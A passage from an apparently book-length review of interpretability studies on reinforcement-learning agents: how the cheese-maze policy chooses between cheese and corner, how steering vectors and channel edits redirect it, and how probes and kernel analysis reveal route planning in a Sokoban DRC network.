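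The team mentioned its other predictions in passing. Turner had expected straight-line distance to the cheese to affect the agent's choice, and the first analysis supported this. The effect of another distance had the opposite sign to the one the team had expected. Turner gave a 30% chance that a first attempt at a second steering vector would work, and it did. He made no prediction before the best-known experiment, which redirected the mouse by changing one activation. Readers can't judge the team's forecasting from these cases, because the team chose which ones to mention.

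Researchers in some other sciences preregister an analysis plan. Here, such a plan would have fixed in advance which mazes to include, which variables to test and what result counted as success. The questionnaire recorded predictions but left most of these choices open. The team used its own judgement for several of them, choosing the variables for its regression after watching the agent and tuning the strength of its edits by hand. A correct prediction shows that somebody expected the result, but it doesn't limit how many analyses the researchers tried before reporting one.

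One commenter suggested an easy improvement, which was to write down what to expect if an assumption holds and what to expect if it fails. When a single prediction turns out wrong, people can explain the error away and keep the assumption they like best. With a probability for each case, Turner could have decided beforehand how much the effect of straight-line distance would count for or against shard theory.

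### When the agent chooses the cheese

The straight-line distance to the cheese on the screen can differ from the number of steps to reach it, because the mouse can't walk through walls. An agent that simply preferred earlier rewards would respond only to the number of steps. Shard theory led Turner to expect that straight-line distance would matter as well, even though the agent sees the whole maze at once.

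Turner, Grietzer and colleagues first ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and used logistic regression to predict whether it reached the cheese. With four distances as inputs, the regression was right in 83.3% of held-out mazes. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese would have been right in 69.1%. One coefficient looked odd because it linked a greater distance between the decision square and the corner to a higher chance of getting the cheese. A reader warned that when inputs are strongly correlated, even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading.

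The warning was justified. If the other inputs explain a share R² of one input's variation, the variance of its coefficient grows by the factor

1 / (1 − R²).

The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distance between them have a correlation of 0.886. With only these two inputs, R² is about 0.785 and the variance inflation factor is about 4.7, which more than doubles the standard error of each coefficient. With all six distances that Mini and colleagues later compared, the factor reached about 108 for two nearly identical measures of the cheese's distance from the top right.

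For the re-analysis, they kept only mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region, which left 5,239. The odd distance dropped out, since it predicted no better than the baseline on its own. They refitted the remaining six distances on 2,000 random splits of the data, and three kept the same sign throughout. (The paper's table prints one of these three with a plus sign, which conflicts with its text and is probably a misprint.) The final model is

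log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405 C − 0.577 S − 0.516 D,

where p is the probability of reaching the cheese, C is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, S is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and D is the straight-line distance between those two. Mini and colleagues trust the signs of the coefficients more than their sizes.

This model predicted the agent's choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the same outcome. The layout of the maze therefore influences the agent's choice, but the three distances leave a good part of it unexplained.

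C contributes most to the model's accuracy, which falls to 75.9% without it. Removing S or D alone lowers accuracy only to 81.9% or 81.7%, because each can largely substitute for the other. In a second set of 10,000 runs, D failed to improve some of the regressions. Mini and colleagues also fitted the model to 13 of the 15 networks, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients of C and S were negative in all 13 networks, while D's coefficient was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. D, the visual distance that Turner had predicted would matter, has the weakest support of the three.

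The same statistical difficulty makes the readers' predictions hard to judge. One reader was 92% confident that, other things being equal, the agent would take the cheese more often when the cheese was fewer steps from the top-right square. In the regression on six distances, the coefficient for this distance had the opposite sign. But it was one of the coefficients that changed sign between analyses, so it is little evidence that the reader was wrong.

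The effect of S could also arise because the agent samples its actions from its probabilities, so a longer route gives it more chances to wander off. Mini and colleagues addressed this with a pair of edited mazes in which the straight-line distance to the cheese was the same but the walls made one route longer. At the decision square itself, the policy's probability of turning towards the cheese was much lower when the route was long. A set of such pairs, including some that vary D while holding S fixed, would provide better evidence about causes than further regressions.

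### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The regression doesn't use the network's internal activations. To study these, the team recorded activations about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations each. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that changed most when the cheese was removed and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations around the cheese and negative ones elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved too. They found eleven such channels by eye. Zeroing channel 55 weakened the pull of the cheese slightly but reliably.

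The team hypothesized that these channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's location. Two predictions follow about resampling, which means replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. If the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the agent's choice should stay the same, however different the walls are. If the other maze has its cheese somewhere else, the agent should act as if its own cheese had moved there.

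Mini and colleagues tested this at the decision squares of 200 mazes by counting how often the most probable action changed. They also measured the average change in action probabilities over all squares of 30 mazes, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking | Most probable action changed | 11% | 40% |
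| 11 cheese-tracking | Average change in probabilities | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random others | Average change in probabilities | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze changed 40% of the agent's choices when the cheese was in a different place and 11% when it was in the same place. Activations from another maze might disrupt the agent's choices for other reasons, such as the different walls, but those reasons apply equally in both cases. The difference of 29 percentage points is therefore the part that depends on the cheese's location. The 11% is weak evidence by itself, since replacing channels that the network ignores would change even fewer choices.

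An effect of 40% also doesn't mean that the hypothesis failed in the other 60% of mazes. A fork usually offers only two sensible directions, and the new location may lie in the one the agent was already taking. A better measure would count only mazes where the new location requires a different turn, and check whether the agent takes it. The paper's pictures suggest that it often would not. When the borrowed activations put the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead, much as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner.

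The averages over all squares are less favourable. Activations borrowed from mazes with the cheese in the same place should have had almost no effect, yet they changed the probabilities more than replacing random channels did. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues found these results somewhat weaker than expected and suspected that they had picked channels with unusually large effects in general. They also noted that an average does not show whether a few crucial squares changed a lot or many squares changed a little. The eleven channels may also carry other information, or their borrowed activations may clash with the rest of the network, as Grant and colleagues found with similar edits to language models. The paper does not report how often replacing random channels changes the most probable action at a decision square, which is the most important comparison for interpreting the headline figures.

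### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If channel 55 carries the cheese's location to the rest of the network, a false signal there should send the mouse to the wrong place. The team set one of the channel's 256 activations to +5.5 and made no other edits. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. As with the implanted memories, general damage is unlikely to explain such a specific result.

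To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. For a target t steps away, they calculated

P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where s₀, s₁, … are the squares on the shortest route and a₀, a₁, … are the moves along it. P is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, so long routes do not get a low score just for being long. On 13-by-13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels.

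These numbers are less impressive than they look because P is measured per step. If every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would have a 1.3% chance of taking ten correct steps in a row to its target. At 0.695, the chance would be 2.6%. The mouse can recover from a wrong step, so it would reach the target more often than this, but the paper doesn't report how often it did. The unedited policy also has a fairly high P for squares near its usual route to the corner. Edits raised P at all distances from that route, but distant squares remained harder to reach. When a reader asked about the far corners of the largest mazes, Turner guessed, without testing this, that edits would succeed about half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right.

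Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other ways of following the cheese besides the eleven channels. That is likely, but a crude artificial signal might also work less well than a natural one even if it reached every relevant channel. Copying the eleven channels' complete activations from a maze with cheese on the target square would help distinguish between these explanations.

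### Steering vectors and their failures

The team's first successful edit changed the whole layer at once. A steering vector is the difference between two sets of activations. For the "cheese vector", they ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse on its starting square both times:

v = h(maze with cheese) − h(maze without cheese).

They then changed the activations at every later step to

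h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the direction and strength of the edit. With α = −1, they subtract the vector. On the starting square this has to work, since h − v is exactly the set of activations without cheese. As soon as the mouse moves, its new position changes h while v stays the same, and the result is no longer guaranteed.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the policy much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the policy incoherent instead, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance. Adding the cheese vector, with α = +1, did not change the probability of seeking the cheese.

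Grietzer proposed that the cheese vector acts on what the network detects, not on how much the agent wants cheese. On this account, subtracting the vector removes the sign of cheese from one part of the image, while adding it repeats what the network has already detected. That would explain why adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly. A vector from one maze should also work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and in the examples that the team tried, it worked up to about two squares away. The account is incomplete, because subtracting the vector made the agent behave exactly as if the cheese were gone in some mazes but not in others.

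A second vector failed when subtracted rather than when added. In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner (2023) took a maze with no path to the extreme top-right corner and made a copy with one. The "top-right vector" is the copy's activations minus the original's. (The formula in the later paper reverses this subtraction, contradicting the paper's own appendix.) Adding the vector drew the mouse to the corner in many mazes, including some not used to compute it, but subtracting it did not make the mouse avoid the corner. A coefficient of 20 broke the policy.

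Nobody has explained this asymmetry. One possibility is that a later unit outputs max(0, x), and that x is already near zero in ordinary mazes. Adding to x would then raise the output, while subtracting from x would barely change it. Recording the later layers at several values of α would show whether this happens. Whatever the cause, neither vector can be used to both strengthen and weaken a goal. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector did produce the effects of both edits, which surprised the team.

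Before testing the cheese vector on the other 14 networks, whose results Turner had deliberately avoided, Turner predicted with 80% confidence that it would visibly work on at least seven. It worked on 12. The result for the n = 2 network was ambiguous, and the n = 1 network never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to suppress. Turner judged success by looking at plots of the agent's moves, but the prediction was still a proper one with a threshold set in advance, and the result showed that the method's success was not specific to one network.

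### Several goals, or another description?

Mini and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing several goals that depend on context. This fits its behaviour better than a single goal of reaching either the cheese or the corner, because in mazes where the two routes split, it reached the cheese 71% of the time but still often went to the corner.

In the comments on the first results, Turner argued from the same facts against the idea that training selects whatever goal earns the most reward. Going to the top-right region does not earn full reward even in training, because the agent still has to find the cheese there, yet the network learned a tendency to go towards the corner. Turner concluded that this falsified extremely confident versions of the idea. A reader replied that hardly anyone holds such versions, since they would also predict that networks simply memorize their training data.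 The result does not rule out more moderate versions.

Another commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it could equally hold the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Turner answered that a motivation is a set of computations that draws the agent towards a target, so changing where the agent "thinks" the target is also changes the motivation. Grietzer added that different channels encoding the cheese's location seemed to start different computations, each drawing the agent to the cheese under slightly different conditions. The commenter accepted that motivations must consist of simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would control a more capable agent, whose plans might change unpredictably.

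The commenter's distinction between changing an agent's goals and changing its information about the maze is worth keeping, because each of the edits could be doing either. A false signal in channel 55 would redirect an agent with a single fixed desire for cheese just as well as one with several goals. Even the top-right vector comes from showing the network a path to the corner, so adding it may make the network respond as if such a path existed. An edit that changed only a goal would have to change how strongly the agent prefers the cheese without changing its information about the maze.

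A single scoring rule might also reproduce the main effects. Suppose an agent gains a little for every step spent near the corner and a fixed amount for the cheese, and discounts later gains. It would take more detours for cheese near the corner and fewer for cheese at the end of a long path. The team considered a rule like this and doubted it would fit the agent's behaviour in detail, but did not test it. The rule does not include D, which is another reason the weak evidence for D matters.

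A reader on the forum where the team posted its work expected the simpler description to prove the better one as agents improve. The reader offered even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3, a stronger learning algorithm, would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. That result would have somewhat surprised Turner. The experiment would show what DreamerV3 learns, but the original network might still have several goals.

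For now, "several context-dependent goals" is a fair summary of what the agent does. It is still vague as a hypothesis about the agent's mechanism, because almost any mixture of behaviour fits it unless someone specifies the goals and their contexts beforehand.

### Follow-ups on the same network and others

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) looked for the error near the end of the network. It compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so the path to the cheese went up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 had a much higher total activation when the mouse needed to go up.

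The next comparison used mazes in which the mouse stood at a decision square and the channel's total exceeded 30. When the cheese was in the training region, it lay upwards in 99.5% of these mazes, and the mouse almost always went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, it lay upwards in only 39% of them, but the mouse still went up in 95%. The later layers seem to respond to the signal in the same way in both cases, even though following it doesn't reliably lead to the cheese when the cheese is outside the training region.

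This suggested that zeroing channel 121 should help the agent when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, since a signal to go up should mostly do harm there. In 1,000 such mazes, the success rate rose from 40% to 52%. The edited agent succeeded in about 157 mazes where the original failed, and the original succeeded in about 35 where the edited agent failed, a difference far too large to be due to chance. General damage to the network is unlikely to explain this result either, but the experiment did not test the effect of zeroing a different channel, and several other channels also seem to favour particular directions.

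In the proposed mechanism, components each push for a direction, and the last layers add up the pushes. This doesn't require goals, but a commenter called it basically a shard theory picture because the components depend on context and the network combines their outputs. If shard theory fits both an agent with several goals and one with a collection of directional pushes, evidence for one over the other does little to test the theory.

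Studying one network closely also leaves open how much of its behaviour is an accident of training. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. Earlier agents had seemed to prefer an object with the right colour to one with the right shape. They traced this preference to agents detecting their target through one colour channel of the image, and found that the choice of channel was arbitrary. A researcher with only one of these agents might have mistaken that arbitrary choice for a general preference.

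### An agent with several targets

The cheese maze has only one object to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (2026), a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends the approach to a game called Heist. In Heist, the agent may have to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks around a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers, and was trained for about 800 million steps.

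In the cheese maze, eleven channels followed the target. In Heist, the study found that the keys and the gem shared channels, although a natural prediction would be separate channels for each. The study sent the agent along the same route four times, with a different object at the end each time, and averaged each channel's activations at every step. For all four objects, the averages rose and fell almost in parallel but at different levels, with mean correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two layers. Sparse autoencoders trained on these layers did not find a separate feature for each object either.

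If the activation level distinguishes the targets, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change the target. The test maze had four arms, one object in each, and no locks. The unedited agent took the blue key first in 93% of runs, although its path to the gem was clear. Adding 4.8 in a late convolutional layer made it take the green key in 94%, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key in 52%. Steering vectors like those in the cheese maze gave much less precise control.

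The study's explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent has yet to visit. These activations rise towards zero as the agent collects the objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Raising all the activations would therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

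This explains the green key but not the red one. The red key comes last, so imitating a later stage should make the agent more likely to take it, but in this layer the agent took it after a downward shift, which the study acknowledges is puzzling. In an earlier layer, an upward shift of only 0.3 made the agent take the red key in 75% of runs. Because the right offset was hard to know in advance, the study tried many values and reported the best. Those results probably overstate how well the same offsets would work in new mazes. They are also a weaker test of the explanation than a direction and size chosen beforehand would be.

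Setting activations to zero gives better evidence about the marked regions than adding offsets, because zero is within the normal range of these activations, whereas the offsets pushed the network into unusual states. When activations were set to zero for parts of the maze, the agent avoided those parts in every reported trial, even though the paths were open. It did so whichever object was there, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect.

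Most of these results come from a single saved version of one network, and the details of individual channels changed during training. The Heist agent also differed from the cheese-maze agent in having more targets, fewer layers and a different training set, any of which could explain why it shared its channels. Training the five-layer network on the cheese maze and looking for cheese-tracking channels would show whether the number of targets explains the sharing.

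## Probes, interventions and repeat studies of planning in Sokoban

The experiments in ForageWorld left open whether a model-free agent can plan. The puzzle game Sokoban is a better test, because one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The player walks around a walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In its general form the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

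The agent in dispute is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent convolutional network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Small filters update the memory at each square using the memory of that square and its neighbours. The most studied version has three layers with 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers for three rounds, called ticks, before every move.

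Planning agents usually have an explicit world model, the predictive component that model-free agents lack. MuZero, for example, learns one and uses it to search through possible futures. The DRC has no explicit world model, yet it outperforms MuZero at Sokoban. It also solves more levels if researchers make it stand still for a few steps at the start. An agent that plans could use this time to improve its plan, but a network that follows complicated rules of thumb might also benefit if it needed several ticks to gather information from across the board.

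### Three conditions and two concepts

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels to find out whether it plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This definition doesn't require a separate world model. If it did, the DRC wouldn't count as planning, whatever the experiments found.

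They then proposed how the network might store a plan. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends on the squares next to it, so they expected the network to plan square by square, using two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will move the next time it steps onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will push the next box that leaves the square.

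Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent will push a box two squares right and then one square up. The box's first two squares have the push direction "right", the third has "up", and the final square has "never".

The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can assign them only after the episode ends. A probe that reads them from the network's activations at the start of the episode is therefore predicting the agent's behaviour.

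### Probes and a baseline that sees only the board

The smallest probes received the 32 activations at one square of one layer's memory. For each class k, a probe calculates

score_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of 32 weights learned for that class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Five classes with 32 weights each make 160 weights in all, too few to memorize much of the training data, which came from 3,000 episodes. Bush and colleagues tested the probes on another 1,000.

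Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because the agent never pushes a box off most squares. A probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. They therefore used the F1 score, which for each class is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For a given class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five classes, so each of the four directions counts as much as "never".

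A good score might still come from the board rather than from a plan. Boxes and targets are visible, and a probe could learn for itself where boxes tend to go. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the contents of the same squares of the board, without the network's activations. Averaging the class scores in their appendix gives these results for the second layer:

| What the probe receives | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
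|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Board contents of one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations in a 3-by-3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Board contents of a 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because the contents of a single square are almost no help in predicting where a box will go. Using the larger patch doubled the baseline's score but raised the score of the probes on activations by only 0.01 to 0.03. The network therefore seems to store information about what will happen at each square in the activations at that square.

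This step could have refuted the hypothesis. If the probes had done no better than the baseline, there would have been little reason to think that the network stored these concepts in a simple form. The probes' success is weaker evidence than their failure would have been. A linear classifier can't work out routes from the raw board, so even the larger baseline is a limited comparison. A nonlinear predictor that saw the whole board would be a stronger one, as would the same probe on an untrained DRC, because probes can succeed even on networks with random weights.

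Bush and colleagues also used probes to test a rival hypothesis, that the agent plans by storing a list of its next actions. They trained probes with 10,240 weights each on a whole layer's memory to predict each of the next ten actions. The probes only slightly outperformed a baseline that saw the whole board, so Bush and colleagues consider the hypothesis falsified. The result shows that their procedure can reject a hypothesis, but it is evidence only against a list that a linear probe can read. The network could store one in a more complicated form.

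### How the plans form

Running the one-square probe on all 64 squares produces a map of arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional mistakes. Bush and colleagues followed these maps from tick to tick in levels they designed to make the routes easy to see. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, which searches from the start and the goal at once until the two searches meet.

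Some maps also suggested that the agent was evaluating its plans. In one level, the first map showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows in the corridor disappeared and a longer route appeared. In other levels, two boxes first had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a detour appeared. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map changed in only three of the five published examples.

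This part of the evidence is qualitative. Bush and colleagues present five examples of each pattern without counting how often it occurs, and they didn't specify beforehand which maps would be evidence against the network evaluating its plans. The arrows may leave a blocked corridor because the network tests its plans, or because its first guesses were poor and improved as information arrived from other squares.

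In the first of two further quantitative tests, the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over 1,000 episodes, the probes predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately as these ticks passed. Flat accuracy would have been evidence against the hypothesis.

The second test used levels with a trap. The agent starts beside a box, which stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the nearest box straight onto the nearest target, it can never get into the corridor. A search that works backwards from the far end should take longer to reach the entrance when the corridor is longer. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, and one, two and three extra steps as the corridors grew to 14 squares. (The paper gives the second length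 as both 4 and 6 squares. It also reports 80 levels of each length, although eight designs in eight orientations would make 64.)

A fixed rule about boxes at corridor entrances would not predict this result. But the result doesn't show what travels along the corridor, since any signal that moved from square to square would take longer to cover a greater distance. The maps provide some evidence about that. In the examples with the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grew backwards until it reached the entrance, and the first push changed only after that.

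### Steering the agent with the probes' own weights

The third condition is that plans influence what the agent does. To test it, Bush and colleagues used each probe's weights as a steering vector. To make a square represent class k, they changed its activations to

g′ = g + w_k.

The probe's score for class k then becomes

g′ · w_k = g · w_k + w_k · w_k.

The last term is always positive, so the score must rise. A new arrow on an edited square therefore provides no evidence. Evidence has to come from changes in the agent's behavior and in the arrows on unedited squares.

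The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these levels gave 200 of each kind. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter option. At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route. They also added the vector for a direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent or the box had gone that way. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

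As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from probes that had random weights, scaled to about the same length. The table gives the average success rate over five probes of each kind, with standard deviations.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
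| Second | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| Third | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The random probes did surprisingly well in some cases. For the agent's path in the third layer, their five results had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have been above 60%. Almost any disturbance along the short path may send some agents the other way. The effect of the trained vectors is therefore best measured by how far they outperform the random ones. In the third layer, the difference is about 71 points for the agent's path and 77 for the box's route, but in the first layer it is only about 25 points for the box's route.

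Bush and colleagues also left out the "never" vectors and kept only the directions. Success rates fell, much further for the agent's path than for the box's route, so much of the success with the agent's path came from discouraging the short path. They also varied the strength of the edits. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones worked less well, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range.

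In another experiment, the researchers tried to help the agent instead of misleading it. They built 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra thinking time. In one version, they edited only the entrance square, adding the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor. This edit specifies nothing about the box, but if the agent uses the vector as part of a plan, it should move the box out of the way to enter.

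At suitable strengths and layers, the edit let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence that the activations work as a plan, since the agent had to respond sensibly to a change in one part of the plan.

The results also differed by layer. In the second layer, editing the agent's path worked very well, while editing the box's push direction worked no better than random vectors. In the third layer, editing the box's direction worked better than editing the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in or just after the second layer. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

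### Training and other networks

If the agent uses the two concepts to plan, they should appear in training at about the same time as the benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes did on a saved network, the more additional levels it solved when given five steps to think. But many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

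They repeated parts of the study on other networks, including a nine-layer DRC with only one tick per move and a network of 24 blocks with no memory. Probes could read the two concepts in both, but edits did not always have the most effect in the layers where the probes were most accurate. In the nine-layer network, edits to a box's route worked far better in the sixth layer than in the eighth, although the probes were slightly more accurate in the eighth. In the network without memory, edits worked best in the first block, long before the block where the probes were most accurate. This may be because one layer can hold a readable copy of a plan that another layer has already made.

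### Reading the plan from channels and weights

A probe combines many activations but doesn't show how the network computes them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this computation in another DRC by examining its channels and weights. Their network also had three layers and three ticks, but they trained it separately, on coloured images and for 2 billion steps instead of 250 million.

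They looked at each of the 96 channels in the network's memory and found that they could interpret many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Twenty channels tracked the movement of boxes, ten tracked the agent, and 29 combined several directions. They called these 59 the path channels. The other 37 included channels for the next action and for the positions of targets and other objects, as well as 21 that they could not interpret.

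To test this classification, they repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier ticks. The network could still recompute those channels from the board and the remaining channels, so the erased channels kept fairly natural values but lost their memory. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the rate by 41.3%. The large difference between groups of equal size supports the classification.

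They then edited channels to change the agent's next action, and compared these edits with ones based on earlier probes.

| What they edited | Agent took the intended action |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% (± 2.1) |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% (± 2.5) |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% (± 2.1) |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% (± 0.7) |

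Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion is too strong for boxes, where the probe did almost as well as the channels. It fits the agent's own movements better, although Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in at least 90% of levels with vectors from their probes. Taufeeque and colleagues did not exclude pushes from their test, while in the levels that Bush and colleagues designed, the agent was walking freely when it had to choose its path. This difference matters because the agent-movement channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

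### How the weights extend and prune a route

The path channels made the weights easier to interpret. A kernel is the small grid of weights through which one channel affects another at nearby squares. Some kernels start a route next to boxes and targets. Others, the plan extension kernels, lengthen it by one square at a time, either straight on or around a corner. A simplified version for a "box right" channel in a single row of squares is

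p′(x) = a p(x − 1) + b p(x + 1) + s(x).

Here p(x) is the activation at square x and p′(x) is its next value. The term with a extends a route forwards from a box, and the term with b extends one backwards from a target. The input s(x) is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route through the term with b, so the route fades and another can replace it. When several directions are active at one square, other kernels let the strongest suppress the rest.

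Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning by making negative activations positive. In one large level, the plan then went through a wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when a planned square had lost more than half its activation in one step and a neighbouring square had been negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that store moves far in the future, but in only 48.9% for channels that store moves in the next ten steps or so. They think negative values have other uses in these short-term channels, such as settling competition between directions.

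Another experiment tested whether the agent usually takes short routes because it compares the lengths of complete routes or because it chooses the route that connects first, which is normally the shorter one. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each with two squares missing. If the agent compared lengths, it should have taken the shorter route, but it took the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it took the shorter. These results come from a single level, but the two explanations made opposite predictions for it.

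Knowing the mechanism also helped Taufeeque and colleagues fix a failure. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they connected. In the simplified formula, if a is 0.9 and we ignore the backward term, a signal of 1 falls to 0.9^20, or about 0.12, after 20 squares. If a is 0.99, a tenth higher, about 0.82 is left. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the memory by 1.2. The agent had previously failed on one type of zigzag level above 15 by 15 squares. It could now solve these levels up to 25 by 25, as well as a 40-by-40 level of another type. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor for the 40-by-40 level, but its appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that strength, so 1.2 is probably correct.

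They examined four more networks trained from different seeds. All four had path channels and similar extension kernels, and most had a clear pattern of competition between directions. They labelled the channels with an automatic method that had agreed only moderately well with hand-assigned labels on the first network.

The description of the first network still doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, switches the plan for no apparent reason.

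### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both studies found that a DRC stores future moves at the squares where they will happen, and that changing the stored moves changes what the agent does. Both also indicate that the DRC plans routes for boxes before routes for the agent. Bush and colleagues suspected this because the maps for boxes contained fewer mistakes than those for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found a likely reason in the weights, where one "agent down" channel copies a "box down" channel, shifted up one square to where the agent has to stand to push the box.

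The agreement about bidirectional search is especially useful because the first study inferred it from pictures, while the second found more direct evidence in kernels that carry a plan in both directions. The two studies are not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both and the second built on the first one's findings. But the second used a separately trained network and a different method, and its interventions could have failed.

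The two studies differ about what a plan contains. Bush and colleagues probed for concepts that cover only the next push from each square. However, one box may need to be pushed right from a square now, and another pushed down from the same square 20 steps later. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network stores the later push in long-term channels and copies it to the short-term ones once the first push is over. The earlier probes could not have revealed this because their labels included only one push per square.

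The larger difference concerns evaluation, the second of the three conditions. Bush and colleagues describe the agent as predicting that a route will fail and forming a better one. In the later account, obstacles produce negative activations that erase routes, and the surviving routes race to connect. Erasing impossible routes does predict one kind of consequence, but the race between long and short routes suggests that the network does not compare their lengths. On a generous reading, the DRC evaluates its plans by checking that they are possible. If planning requires comparing outcomes, the second condition is only partly met.

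Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They liken the path activations to a value function, an estimate of how good each action is, but list differences, including that the activations don't account for a route's length. They have much stronger evidence for how the routes grow than for this label, which depends on how closely the activations must resemble a value function.

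### AI agents repeat the investigation

Another way to check a result is to give the network and the question to investigators who don't know the answer. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents a trained Sokoban policy and its environment, and asked whether such policies form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. They withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues and switched off internet access.

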